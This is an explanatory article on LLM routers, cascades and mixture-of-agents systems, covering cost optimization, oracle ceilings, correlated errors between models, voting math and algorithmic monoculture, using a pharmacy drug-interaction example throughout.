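# Model routers, cascades and mixture-of-agents systems: do they keep AI behavior diverse?

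## What routers, cascades and mixture-of-agents systems do, and what diversity means here

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers written queries with text. Most products built on such models send every query to one model that a developer picked in advance. A growing number instead choose a model for each query, or use several models to answer it, partly because models differ in price. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) report in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that the most expensive model in a single provider's range costs 10 to 100 times as much as the cheapest.

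Each of these systems has a pool of models it can call (some papers say "roster"). A router reads the query and chooses one model from the pool to answer it. A cascade calls models in order, usually cheapest first, and stops when an answer passes a check. In a mixture of agents, several models draft answers and a model merges the drafts into one.

Routers, cascades and mixture-of-agents systems all draw on more than one model. Whether this keeps AI behavior diverse depends on how they handle a query and on what "diverse" means.

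### One query, followed through each design

Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy's chat service, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" The combination raises the risk of bleeding, so the question has a right answer and getting it wrong is dangerous.

Microsoft offers a router in Foundry, its platform for developers who build on AI models. As Microsoft describes it, a small machine-learning model (not a language model) takes in the patient's question, the earlier conversation and the pharmacy's standing instructions. It estimates which model in the pool will give the best result, and weighs cost according to the mode the pharmacy has set (Balanced, Cost or Quality). The patient receives the chosen model's answer as written, and the pharmacy's software also receives the model's name. The other models never get the question, so nobody learns what they would have answered.

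OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, has a similar product called *Auto Router*. It weighs task difficulty, benchmark results, current prices and the savings from reusing already processed text. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 in 2025, but it chooses only among OpenAI's own models (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *RouterArena*).

In a cascade, the patient's question goes first to the smallest model, which writes a complete answer. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router includes such a cascade, and its *Confidence* documentation describes several ways to score the answer. The software can average the log probabilities that the model assigned to the words in its answer, or measure the margin between each chosen word fragment and the runner-up. It can also prompt the same model to grade its own answer, or send the answer to a separate verifying model.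 If the score reaches a threshold (0.72 in the sample configuration), the patient gets the answer. Otherwise the question goes to the next model. An easy question needs only one call, but a hard one can go through every model in the pool, one after another, while the patient waits.

A cascade relies on its check to decide when to stop. The documentation lists as a known limitation that confidence computed from probabilities may not track factual correctness. If a small model is confidently wrong about warfarin, the cascade ends and the stronger models never run.

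Snowflake, a database company, uses a cascade in its query engine. A fast model handles most rows of a table and passes those it is unsure about to a stronger model. *Cortex AISQL* (2025) reports that the cascade runs two to six times faster while keeping 90–95% of the stronger model's quality.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the mixture of agents and named its two roles. A proposer drafts an answer, and an aggregator merges the drafts. In the paper's default system, six openly available models would each answer the warfarin question independently. Each would then receive all six drafts and write a new one. Finally, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat would merge the second set into a single answer, for a total of thirteen model calls. The merging prompt includes a warning that some drafts may be biased or incorrect and an instruction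 not to simply copy them.

Commercial versions use fewer steps. OpenRouter's *Fusion*, released in June 2026, sends the query to a panel of models in parallel, by default one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge model lists where the drafts agree, where they contradict each other and what they leave out. It then writes the final answer from that list, and the customer pays for all of these model calls.

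The patient still gets one text. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a similar feature that can keep the drafts in a record that the system's operator may inspect. In that feature, only the final judge can use tools, such as a web search or a booking system, so one model decides which actions the system takes, however many models contributed drafts.

Some products fit these categories badly. Microsoft 365 Copilot's Model Council feature runs research agents based on GPT and Claude on the same question. According to Microsoft, the user gets both full reports plus a summary, so the merging step removes nothing. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a cheaper model that writes the whole output but can call a stronger one for a short plan.

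Some systems combine these approaches. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a router cannot revise its choice after the answer arrives, while an ordinary cascade can reconsider but cannot freely choose the next model. It describes a system that decides at every step whether to stop or to call any model not yet used. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes a system that developers call under a single model name, and that picks a single model, a cascade or a panel for each request. The categories are therefore best read as descriptions of what happens to a query, since one product may contain all of them.

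A mixture of agents is easy to confuse with a mixture-of-experts model, which is a single language model. Some of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called "experts", and a gating component sends each word fragment to a few of them. Elbakoury and colleagues explain that this routing happens within one pass through one network, is trained jointly with the rest of the model, and is hidden from the application. Such a model therefore counts as one member of a pool, however many experts it has. Load balancing doesn't add variety either, because it spreads requests over interchangeable copies.

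### What the systems are for

Developers build these systems to lower cost, to raise accuracy, or both. Elbakoury and colleagues write the cost aim as an optimization problem. Let π_i(x) be the probability that the router sends query x to model i, c_i(x) the cost of that model's answer and q_i(x) its expected quality. The router should then

minimize the average over queries of Σ π_i(x) c_i(x),

subject to the average over queries of Σ π_i(x) q_i(x) being at least Q_min,

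where Q_min is the lowest acceptable average quality. With one cheap and one expensive model, the saving depends on the price ratio ρ and on the share φ of queries that go to the expensive model. Compared with sending everything to the expensive model, cost falls by a factor of ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ). At a hypothetical price ratio of 25, a router that sends 5% of queries to the expensive model cuts cost about elevenfold. Long queries can spoil this. If the expensive model gets only 2% of queries but each is a hundred times as long as the rest, a nominal saving of seventeenfold shrinks to about 1.5.

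The accuracy aim rests on the hope that a pool can do better than its best member. vLLM reports 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for a system that combines several commercial models, against 94.3% for the best single model in its comparison. (These are the developers' own figures.)

Researchers often measure how much a system could still improve by comparing it with an oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer each query correctly. The oracle gap is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and a real system with the same pool of models. (*Cortex AISQL* uses "oracle model" to mean the stronger model in Snowflake's cascade.) Researchers also compare routers with a random baseline, which picks between models by chance, at the same average cost. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) found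 that none of six commercial routers beat a random choice between two well-chosen models.

Neither aim includes variety, and neither do the five measures in Lu and colleagues' public comparison of routers: accuracy, cost, how often the router picks the cheapest correct model, added delay, and robustness. They define robustness as the share of queries for which the router picks the same model after a rewording, so a router that sent every query to one model would get a perfect robustness score.

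An average can also hide failures that are concentrated in one type of query. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine an expensive model that is always right and a cheap one that is right on 99% of queries but always wrong on one type of question about drug interactions. A router that sends everything to the cheap model would meet a target of "99% of frontier quality" exactly, while misinforming every patient who asks that type of question.

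### Three things that "diversity" can mean

One meaning of diversity is how evenly a router spreads queries over the models in its pool. Selection concentration is how uneven that spread is. It can be summarized by the effective number of models, which is one divided by the sum of the squared traffic shares. This number equals the size of the pool when the shares are equal, and 1 when one model gets every query.

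LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many models, tested its own router on 8,399 prompts from RouterArena. It reports that 79% went to Anthropic's Haiku, 17% to Sonnet and 4% to Opus, which gives an effective number of models of about 1.5. In a simulation on developers' conversations, the shares were 48%, 27% and 25%, for an effective number of about 2.7. The effective number depends on the traffic as well as the router, so a vendor cannot quote one value for all customers.

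Cost savings lower this number. The router in the earlier example, which sent 5% of queries to the expensive model and cut cost elevenfold, has an effective number of 1.1. The number can be this low even when the router works as intended, because in the formula the saving grows as the expensive model's share shrinks.

Diversity can also mean that models fail on different queries. Error correlation is how much two models tend to fail on the same queries, and models are decorrelated when it is low. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of queries will both be wrong on 1% if their failures are independent, but on 10% if their failures coincide completely. In the second case, no router can avoid the errors by choosing between the two models. Error correlation is a property of the pool of models and doesn't depend on the router's choices.

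The remaining meaning is output diversity, which is how much the answers to one question differ in content. It matters most when there is no single right answer, as with a request for a story or for the strongest arguments about a carbon tax. Two models' answers can differ in emphasis even when both are right, or contain different mistakes when both are wrong.

A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, a system might have a pool of two models, A and B, that cost the same. Users ask the system ten factual questions, and many users also ask it to name a new bakery.

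| System | Traffic to A and B | Questions A gets wrong | Questions B gets wrong | Bakery names users receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread traffic only | 50% and 50% | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | The same name every time |
| Decorrelated pool only | 100% and 0% | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | The same name every time |
| Varied answers only | 100% and 0% | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | A different name for each user |

With spread traffic only, the effective number of models is 2, the highest possible, but no user benefits. Both models get question 1 wrong, and even the oracle scores eight out of ten. With a decorrelated pool only, the oracle would score ten out of ten, but the real system scores eight because model B never runs. That is an oracle gap of 20 percentage points, and users see none of the pool's variety. Varied answers don't require a second model, since a single model that picks its words partly by chance can produce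 them.

If the router for the decorrelated pool instead picks a model by coin toss for each query, average accuracy stays at eight out of ten. Every user used to get a wrong answer to question 1. Now about half of them do, and the same is true of questions 2, 3 and 4. The two systems have the same accuracy score, but a user who wants a second opinion could tell them apart.

### Where variety can be kept or lost

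Variety can exist among the drafts for one query, across the queries of one application, or across many applications and users. A mixture of agents may start with very different drafts but lose the differences when the same aggregator writes every final answer. A router gets only one answer per query, so it has no variety among drafts, but it may use many models over a day's traffic.

Diversity can increase within each organization while decreasing across organizations. Suppose a hundred pharmacies each use one fixed model, and twenty pharmacies use each of five models. If one model is wrong about warfarin, only the twenty pharmacies using it give the wrong answer. Then all hundred adopt the same router, with the same settings and those five models as its pool. Each pharmacy now uses up to five models, but the warfarin question goes to the same model everywhere. If that model is wrong, all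 hundred pharmacies give the wrong answer.

Commercial routers can let some customers' choices affect which models other customers get more directly than this. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* describes a router that, for a time in 2026, sorted each prompt into one of about thirty task types. The router looked up which models OpenRouter's customers had spent money on for that type over the past seven days, then applied the price tier the customer had set. When customers moved a type of task to a new model, the router started sending other customers' prompts of that type to it within days. The company's later description of the product no longer mentions this rule.

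Monoculture means that many decisions depend on one model, or on models that behave alike, so the decisions go wrong together. When failures are correlated, people can't escape an error by asking elsewhere. A patient who gets a wrong answer from one pharmacy gets the same wrong answer from the next. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan also proved that a group of decision-makers can end up worse off if they all adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the alternatives.

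Training a router for accuracy can lead it to use several models or only one. A router can get more correct answers than its best model gives only if its pool is decorrelated. It will use several models if it can tell which queries another model would answer better than the strongest one, but otherwise it does best, on average, to send everything to the strongest model within its budget. The evidence therefore needs to show whether these systems preserve the decorrelation in their pools or converge on whichever model scores best.

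## Theory: when combining models helps, and why choosing the best one removes variety

Simple probability shows how much a router can gain from models that fail on different queries, and how well it has to predict which model will be right.

### A ceiling for every system that picks an answer

Suppose every query has one right answer. The oracle then fails only when every model in the pool fails, so

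oracle accuracy = 1 − β,

where β is the share of queries on which all the models fail. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that the same ceiling applies to any system whose output is always one of the pool's own answers. That includes routers, cascades and majority votes. The most such a system can gain over the best single model is

largest gain = (share of queries that the best model gets wrong) − β.

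If the best model fails on 10% of queries and all the models in the pool fail together on only 4%, perfect routing raises the success rate by six percentage points over the best model alone. If the other models are copies of the best one, they all fail on the same 10%, so perfect routing adds nothing, however many copies there are.

The ceiling for a perfect router varies a lot between subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of fifteen models scored 90.5% and that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a perfect router could gain 7.9 points over the best model. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), nine models answered 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. The best model got 34.2% right, and all nine failed on 42.1%, so the ceiling was 57.9%. Strict grading partly explains this low ceiling,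 because on more than half of the questions that no model got right, the graders marked all nine answers "partial".

A mixture of agents can in principle exceed the ceiling, because the aggregator writes a new text and may reach an answer that none of the drafts contained. The aggregator can also produce a wrong answer from correct drafts.

It is tempting to estimate β from the error correlation between pairs of models, but that doesn't work for pools of three or more. Here are two invented pools, each facing four questions:

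| Pool | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | Model C fails on | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 3 out of 4 |
| Y | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 4 out of 4 |

In both pools, each model fails on half the questions, and each pair of models fails together on exactly one. This is the number expected by chance, so every pairwise error correlation is zero. But in pool X, every model fails on question 1, so no router can get it right.

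Chen suggests that real pools look more like X, because some queries are hard for every model. Suppose 5% of queries defeat all models, and each model independently fails on 10% of the rest. Three models then fail together on 5.1% of queries and ten models on 5.0%, so adding models never lifts the ceiling above 95%. (On one set of mathematics problems, he found that 67 models all failed about 2.5 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied, though that rests on only 17 problems.)

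Because model outputs are random, a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a query correctly. A router that picks one model succeeds 10% of the time. An oracle that succeeds if any of the ten answers is right does so 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time, if the runs are independent. The difference comes from having ten tries, so no router that makes one call can capture it.

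In his data on eleven open models, this effect was 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. An oracle gap on a benchmark may therefore be due partly to luck as well as to poor routing.

### What ten similar opinions are worth

Some systems average several models' judgments instead of choosing one. Suppose N models each score the same essay. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

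σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

An average of M independent scores would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scores that the N correlated ones are worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Ten models are equivalent to ten independent ones when r = 0, and to one when r = 1. When r = 0.68, they are equivalent to 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number, M, can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.47 here.

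*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of language models that grade other models' work. The formula seems to hold in practice, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a real nine-member panel followed it closely and provided about 2.2 effective votes.

M differs from the effective number of models, which describes how queries are distributed among them. A router that spreads queries evenly over ten models has an effective number of ten, even if the models are so alike that combining their answers is equivalent to combining 1.4 independent ones.

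The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that models don't share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) splits each model's tendency to err on a query into two parts:

Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ.

U is the same for all models and might reflect overlapping training data, while ξ is specific to each model. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and a model gives a wrong answer when Z exceeds a threshold. For a model that is wrong on 20% of queries, the threshold is 0.84.

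When a very large number of such models vote, their individual parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong whenever √r × U exceeds 0.84. With r = 0.68, that happens on about 15% of queries. Adding more voters can therefore cut the error rate only from 20% to about 15%, whereas with independent voters it would fall towards zero.

Here r is the correlation between the hidden tendencies Z. It is usually higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong marks. Josef Chen reports that an earlier version of his analysis confused the two correlations, which made joint failures look 32 times as common as predicted instead of 2.5 times.

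### Why a vote can lose to its best member

Combining answers isn't guaranteed to help when models' errors are independent, but it can. Suppose three models with independent errors vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6%, almost ten points better than any one model.

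Now suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The weaker models change the outcome only when they agree with each other against the strong one. They outvote it when it is right on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of questions and correct it on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. The vote is therefore right 90 − 14.4 + 3.6 = 79.2% of the time, well below the strong model's 90%. The two weaker models would each have to be right 75% of the time for the vote to match the strong model alone.

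Weighting the votes solves the accuracy problem but removes the variety. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right. That gives the strong model a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each. The two weaker models have a combined weight of only 0.8, so the best weighted vote always matches the strong model's answer.

On the Colombian law test, a plain vote among the fifteen models scored 84.3%, about six points below the best model. A correct minority can win a multiple-choice vote if the wrong votes are split among several options, but here the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

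### Why a sensible router may use only one model

A router doesn't have to outvote anyone, but it does have to predict which model will be right.

Suppose models A and B cost the same. For each query, the router predicts how much more likely A is to be right than B, and it chooses B only if this predicted gap is negative. Let the gap average 0.05 in A's favor and vary across queries in a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is 0.20, zero lies a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, and 40% of queries fall below zero and go to B. With a smaller standard deviation, B gets far fewer:

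| Standard deviation of predicted gap | Queries sent to B | Effective number of models | Accuracy gained over always using A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 1.9 | 5.7 points |
| 0.05 | 16% | 1.4 | 0.4 points |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 1.01 | 0.004 points |

(The last column assumes that the predictions are right on average.)

All three rows could describe the same two models. Suppose the true gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.20. A router that predicts the gap perfectly matches the top row. A well-calibrated router whose predictions have a correlation of only 0.25 with the true gap will make more cautious predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.10, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the router almost never chooses B, although B is still the better choice on 40% of queries.

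Concentrating traffic on one model can therefore be the best response to a weak signal. In the bottom row, sending a random half of the traffic to B would make selection much more even but would lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

Prices shift the balance without changing the logic. Josef Chen shows that under a fixed budget the best router sends each type of query to the model with the highest value of

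q − λc,

where q is the model's expected quality, c its price and λ the amount of quality that a dollar is worth to the buyer. If B's lower price is worth 0.10 in these terms, A's average lead of 0.05 becomes a deficit of 0.05. B then gets 60%, 84% or 99.4% of queries. A weak signal thus concentrates traffic on whichever model is the better deal on average.

Real routers sometimes behave this way. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that always chose the same model when its developers removed all information about the query, but used all ten models in its pool when they restored that information. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), current routers have limited accuracy because they mostly learn which models are strong overall.

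Concentration can also come from a mistake in training. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a small model succeeds on 60% of queries and a mid-priced one on 90%, and the developer wants a success rate of at least 85%. The developer labels each training query with the cheapest model that succeeded, so 60% of the labels are "small". If the router can tell little from the query, it learns to guess the most common label, sends everything to the small model and misses the target by 25 percentage points. If the developer had instead trained it to predict each model's chance of success, it would have chosen the mid-priced model.

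*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a router whose training labels picked the smallest model 79.3% of the time. Randomly shuffling the labels produced the same behavior, so the router's choices barely depended on the queries. It is impossible to tell from traffic shares alone whether a router has failed in this way or is responding sensibly to a weak signal.

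### Many firms, one router

Traffic shares also don't reveal whether different firms get the same model for the same query. The following calculation is this reference's own.

Suppose a pool has three models with traffic shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and two pharmacies receive the same question. If each pharmacy draws a model independently according to those shares, they use the same model 54% of the time (49% for the first model, 4% for the second and 1% for the third). If they share a deterministic router and send it the same text, they use the same model every time. Both cases can have the same traffic shares, and so the same effective number of models (1.85).

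This matters to a patient who wants a second opinion. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose also that the choice of model is unrelated to which one is right. Each pharmacy is then wrong on 10% of questions, whether the pharmacies share a router or draw their models independently. With a shared router, a patient who asks two pharmacies gets two wrong answers on 10% of questions. With independent draws, the two pharmacies use the same model with probability 0.54 and different models with probability 0.46, so both are wrong on 0.54 × 10% + 0.46 × 1% = 5.9% of questions. If the patient asks ten pharmacies, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 10% with the shared router, but about 0.7% with independent draws.

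Real deployments probably fall in between. Microsoft's router also reads the pharmacy's instructions, so two pharmacies may get different models for the same question. Small differences in wording can also change which model a router picks when two models have nearly equal scores, as they often did in *OrcaRouter*.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

In the pharmacy example, sharing a router doesn't lower any firm's average accuracy. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can lower firms' average accuracy when they compete for the same things.

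In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but unknown to them. Each firm chooses whether to use a ranking from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm that both firms can use. Both kinds of ranking are imperfect. The two evaluators' errors are independent, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

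A small example shows what can go wrong. Let three candidates be worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a human ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, each such pair makes a ranking 2.2 times less likely, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
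|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.641 | 0.619 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 0.619 on average, less than the 0.621 they would have got if both had kept their human evaluators. When both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so the second firm to hire has to take the runner-up. A separate ranking would have given that firm a chance to avoid the algorithm's mistakes.

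Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is still better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking. This implies that a firm hiring second does better with a fresh ranking than with the one its competitor used.
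- A firm hiring second with a human ranking does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the humans. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm prefers its own human, because an independent ranking is worth more. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually reaches a point where it would do equally well with either. But at that point each firm would do better if both used humans, because the competition would be weaker. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but the improvement is too small to make up for what both lose by not using humans.

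The result depends on the type of error in the rankings. The conditions always hold under the Mallows model, the type of ranking error in the example. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in their estimated values follow a normal distribution or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. But with fifteen candidates and Laplace errors, the first condition can fail, and a firm may prefer to share its competitor's ranking. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing has no effect.

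The loss may also be small. It is about 0.2% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved a limit for any number of firms and sources of advice. If no candidate has a negative value, and rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, selfish choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total. (The precise condition is somewhat stricter.)

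The argument divides the people hired under the best arrangement into two groups. Some are also hired by an earlier firm under the selfish arrangement, so their value isn't lost. The rest are still available when their firm's turn comes, so that firm could do about as well by changing its source of advice. One of these groups accounts for at least half the value, and the firms must already be getting that much, because otherwise some firm would want to switch. Without the condition on rankings, the loss has no limit.

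### Which assumptions carry over to routing

Some parts of the hiring model fit routers well. A firm adopts a router because it expects better or cheaper answers, and it has no reason to consider how its choice affects other firms. Firms that use the same router with the same settings also get similar advice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare a shared algorithm with human evaluators whose errors are independent. This alternative fits routers less well, because a firm that gives up a shared router would probably choose another language model, which may make many of the same mistakes. Firms would then benefit less from choosing separately.

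The biggest difference is that the firms in the theorem compete for a limited resource. If one firm hires a candidate, the other can't, but a correct answer about warfarin is just as useful to the second patient as to the first. Without that competition, each firm's result depends only on its own accuracy, so the average improves if every firm adopts a more accurate router. The theorem then doesn't apply, although the firms' failures are still correlated. The theorem is more relevant when firms use routed models to choose employees or investments, or to name a new bakery, since a name is worth less once a competitor has taken it.

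Raghavan himself has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. They accept that this reasoning fails if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because different algorithms then give people more chances to pass. Medical advice resembles the threshold case, since any number of pharmacies can give the right answer.

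Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm built by combining many others can perform at least as well as using those algorithms separately, though they are unsure whether combining all of them is feasible in practice. A mixture of agents is an attempt at this kind of combination, but a router isn't, since it sends each query to only one model.

### Can training stop models from failing together?

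Choosing between models can't help with queries that every model in the pool gets wrong. One alternative is to train models that fail on different queries. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far this is possible when all the models learn from one dataset. The models answer yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and the goal is to reduce the probability that all k models are wrong about the same person.

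If a model trained on a random dataset has a 10% chance of being wrong about a given person, three models trained on independent datasets have a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of all being wrong about that person. If the models share a dataset, that chance depends on where their errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose a group of qualified applicants makes up one in a thousand people. A random dataset of a thousand people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If that happens, any number of models trained on the dataset may all reject the group's members, because none has any evidence about them. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing the probability of joint failure to γ sometimes requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to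 log(1/γ).

Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the starting values of the model. Here, training several models on the same data can help. The main positive result concerns training methods whose predictions depend mostly on these random choices and little on which dataset they happen to get. Let ρ be the largest probability, for any person, that two runs with the same random choices but different datasets disagree about them. Let q be the probability that a single run is wrong about a given person, and assume q is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets, the probability that k runs with fresh random choices are all wrong about that person is at most

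(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the bound for three models is 0.2³ = 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. A method with such stable results still produces variety because, when the dataset hardly matters, the random choices decide the outcome. New random choices give the next model another chance to be right.

This stability takes a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer who doesn't need stability for other reasons should usually collect k times as much data and train each model on a separate part.

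They leave models that share pretrained components for future work, and their theorems don't cover chat models directly. Still, the distinction is useful for judging a pool of models. If several companies' models fail because the same information is missing from all their training data, adding another model trained without that information won't help, but it might help if the failures depend on chance during training.

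### What the models leave out

These calculations treat the world as fixed while the algorithms make their choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) criticizes earlier research on monoculture for the same assumption. In its model of a freight market, AI agents at first agree as strongly as that research predicts, but prices, capacities and ratings then respond, and whether the agreement lasts depends on the rules of the market. Similarly, a popular model might become slower or more expensive, which would push a router towards other models. Feedback could also reinforce a model's popularity, as in OpenRouter's earlier design, where customers' spending on a model attracted more traffic to it.

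The router in the table also knows the average quality of both models from the start. In the bottom row, a real router that learns from its own traffic would get only six observations of model B per thousand queries. If B improved, the router might take a long time to detect the change. Sending B some extra queries would reduce accuracy now but could improve later choices, a benefit the calculations leave out.

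Averages can also hide which groups bear the errors. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more correlated rankings can make a market more efficient overall but may increase inequality if the correlation is stronger for one group than for another. A router could have the same effect if it sent one group's questions to a single model and spread another group's across several.

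Finally, most of these results assume that answers are right or wrong, or that candidates have a true value, and they don't count variety itself as a benefit. If every model suggests the same acceptable name for a bakery, the oracle accuracy is 100% and the router's calculation gives no reason to call a second model, even though every customer gets the same name.

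## Measurements of how differently models in a pool fail

A router can only use differences that exist in its pool. Researchers measure these differences by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Some count how often two models are wrong on the same question, which limits how accurate a router choosing between them can be. Others count how often two models give the same wrong answer. This matters more for a vote or a mixture of agents, where matching wrong answers can outweigh a correct one.

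### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that keep every model's answer to every question. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM provided answers from 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions with four options.

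Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched. On HELM, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Nearly every pair exceeded the random level. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

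These percentages don't measure how often two models fail together. Two models could each be wrong on 10% of questions, both be wrong on only 1%, and give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. A router could do very well with that pair, because at least one model would be right on 99% of questions.

Random picking is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who have never met may both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, five times on each question in ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong options were. On their scale, 0 means the pair made no more matching errors than expected, and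 1 means it made the maximum possible.

Groups of similar pairs averaged about 0.17 and groups of dissimilar pairs about 0.09, so even models that seemed quite different had some excess shared errors. The correction uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the score. Tieman and Markou measured similarity on separate, open-ended prompts by testing how much better a program compressed two models' texts together than separately. Similarity in meaning didn't predict shared errors, with a score of 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A developer who picks models because their advice sounds different may therefore get a pool that fails on the same questions.

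### Which models resemble each other

Kim and colleagues also estimated which traits go with more matching errors:

| Trait of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

(The last row adds up three of their coefficients.) The HELM column is discouraging for developers building a pool, who will usually want the most accurate models from several companies. Choosing two models from different companies lowers the expected matching rate by about two points, but choosing two accurate models raises it by more than thirteen.

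Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It starts from the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over questions:

observed agreement = average of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the right answer, two independent models would agree at a rate of

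expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where k is the number of options. CAPA is then

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%. If they give the same answer on 75% of questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an older measure based only on whether each model was right.

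Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different network design, Mamba, didn't clearly prevent it.

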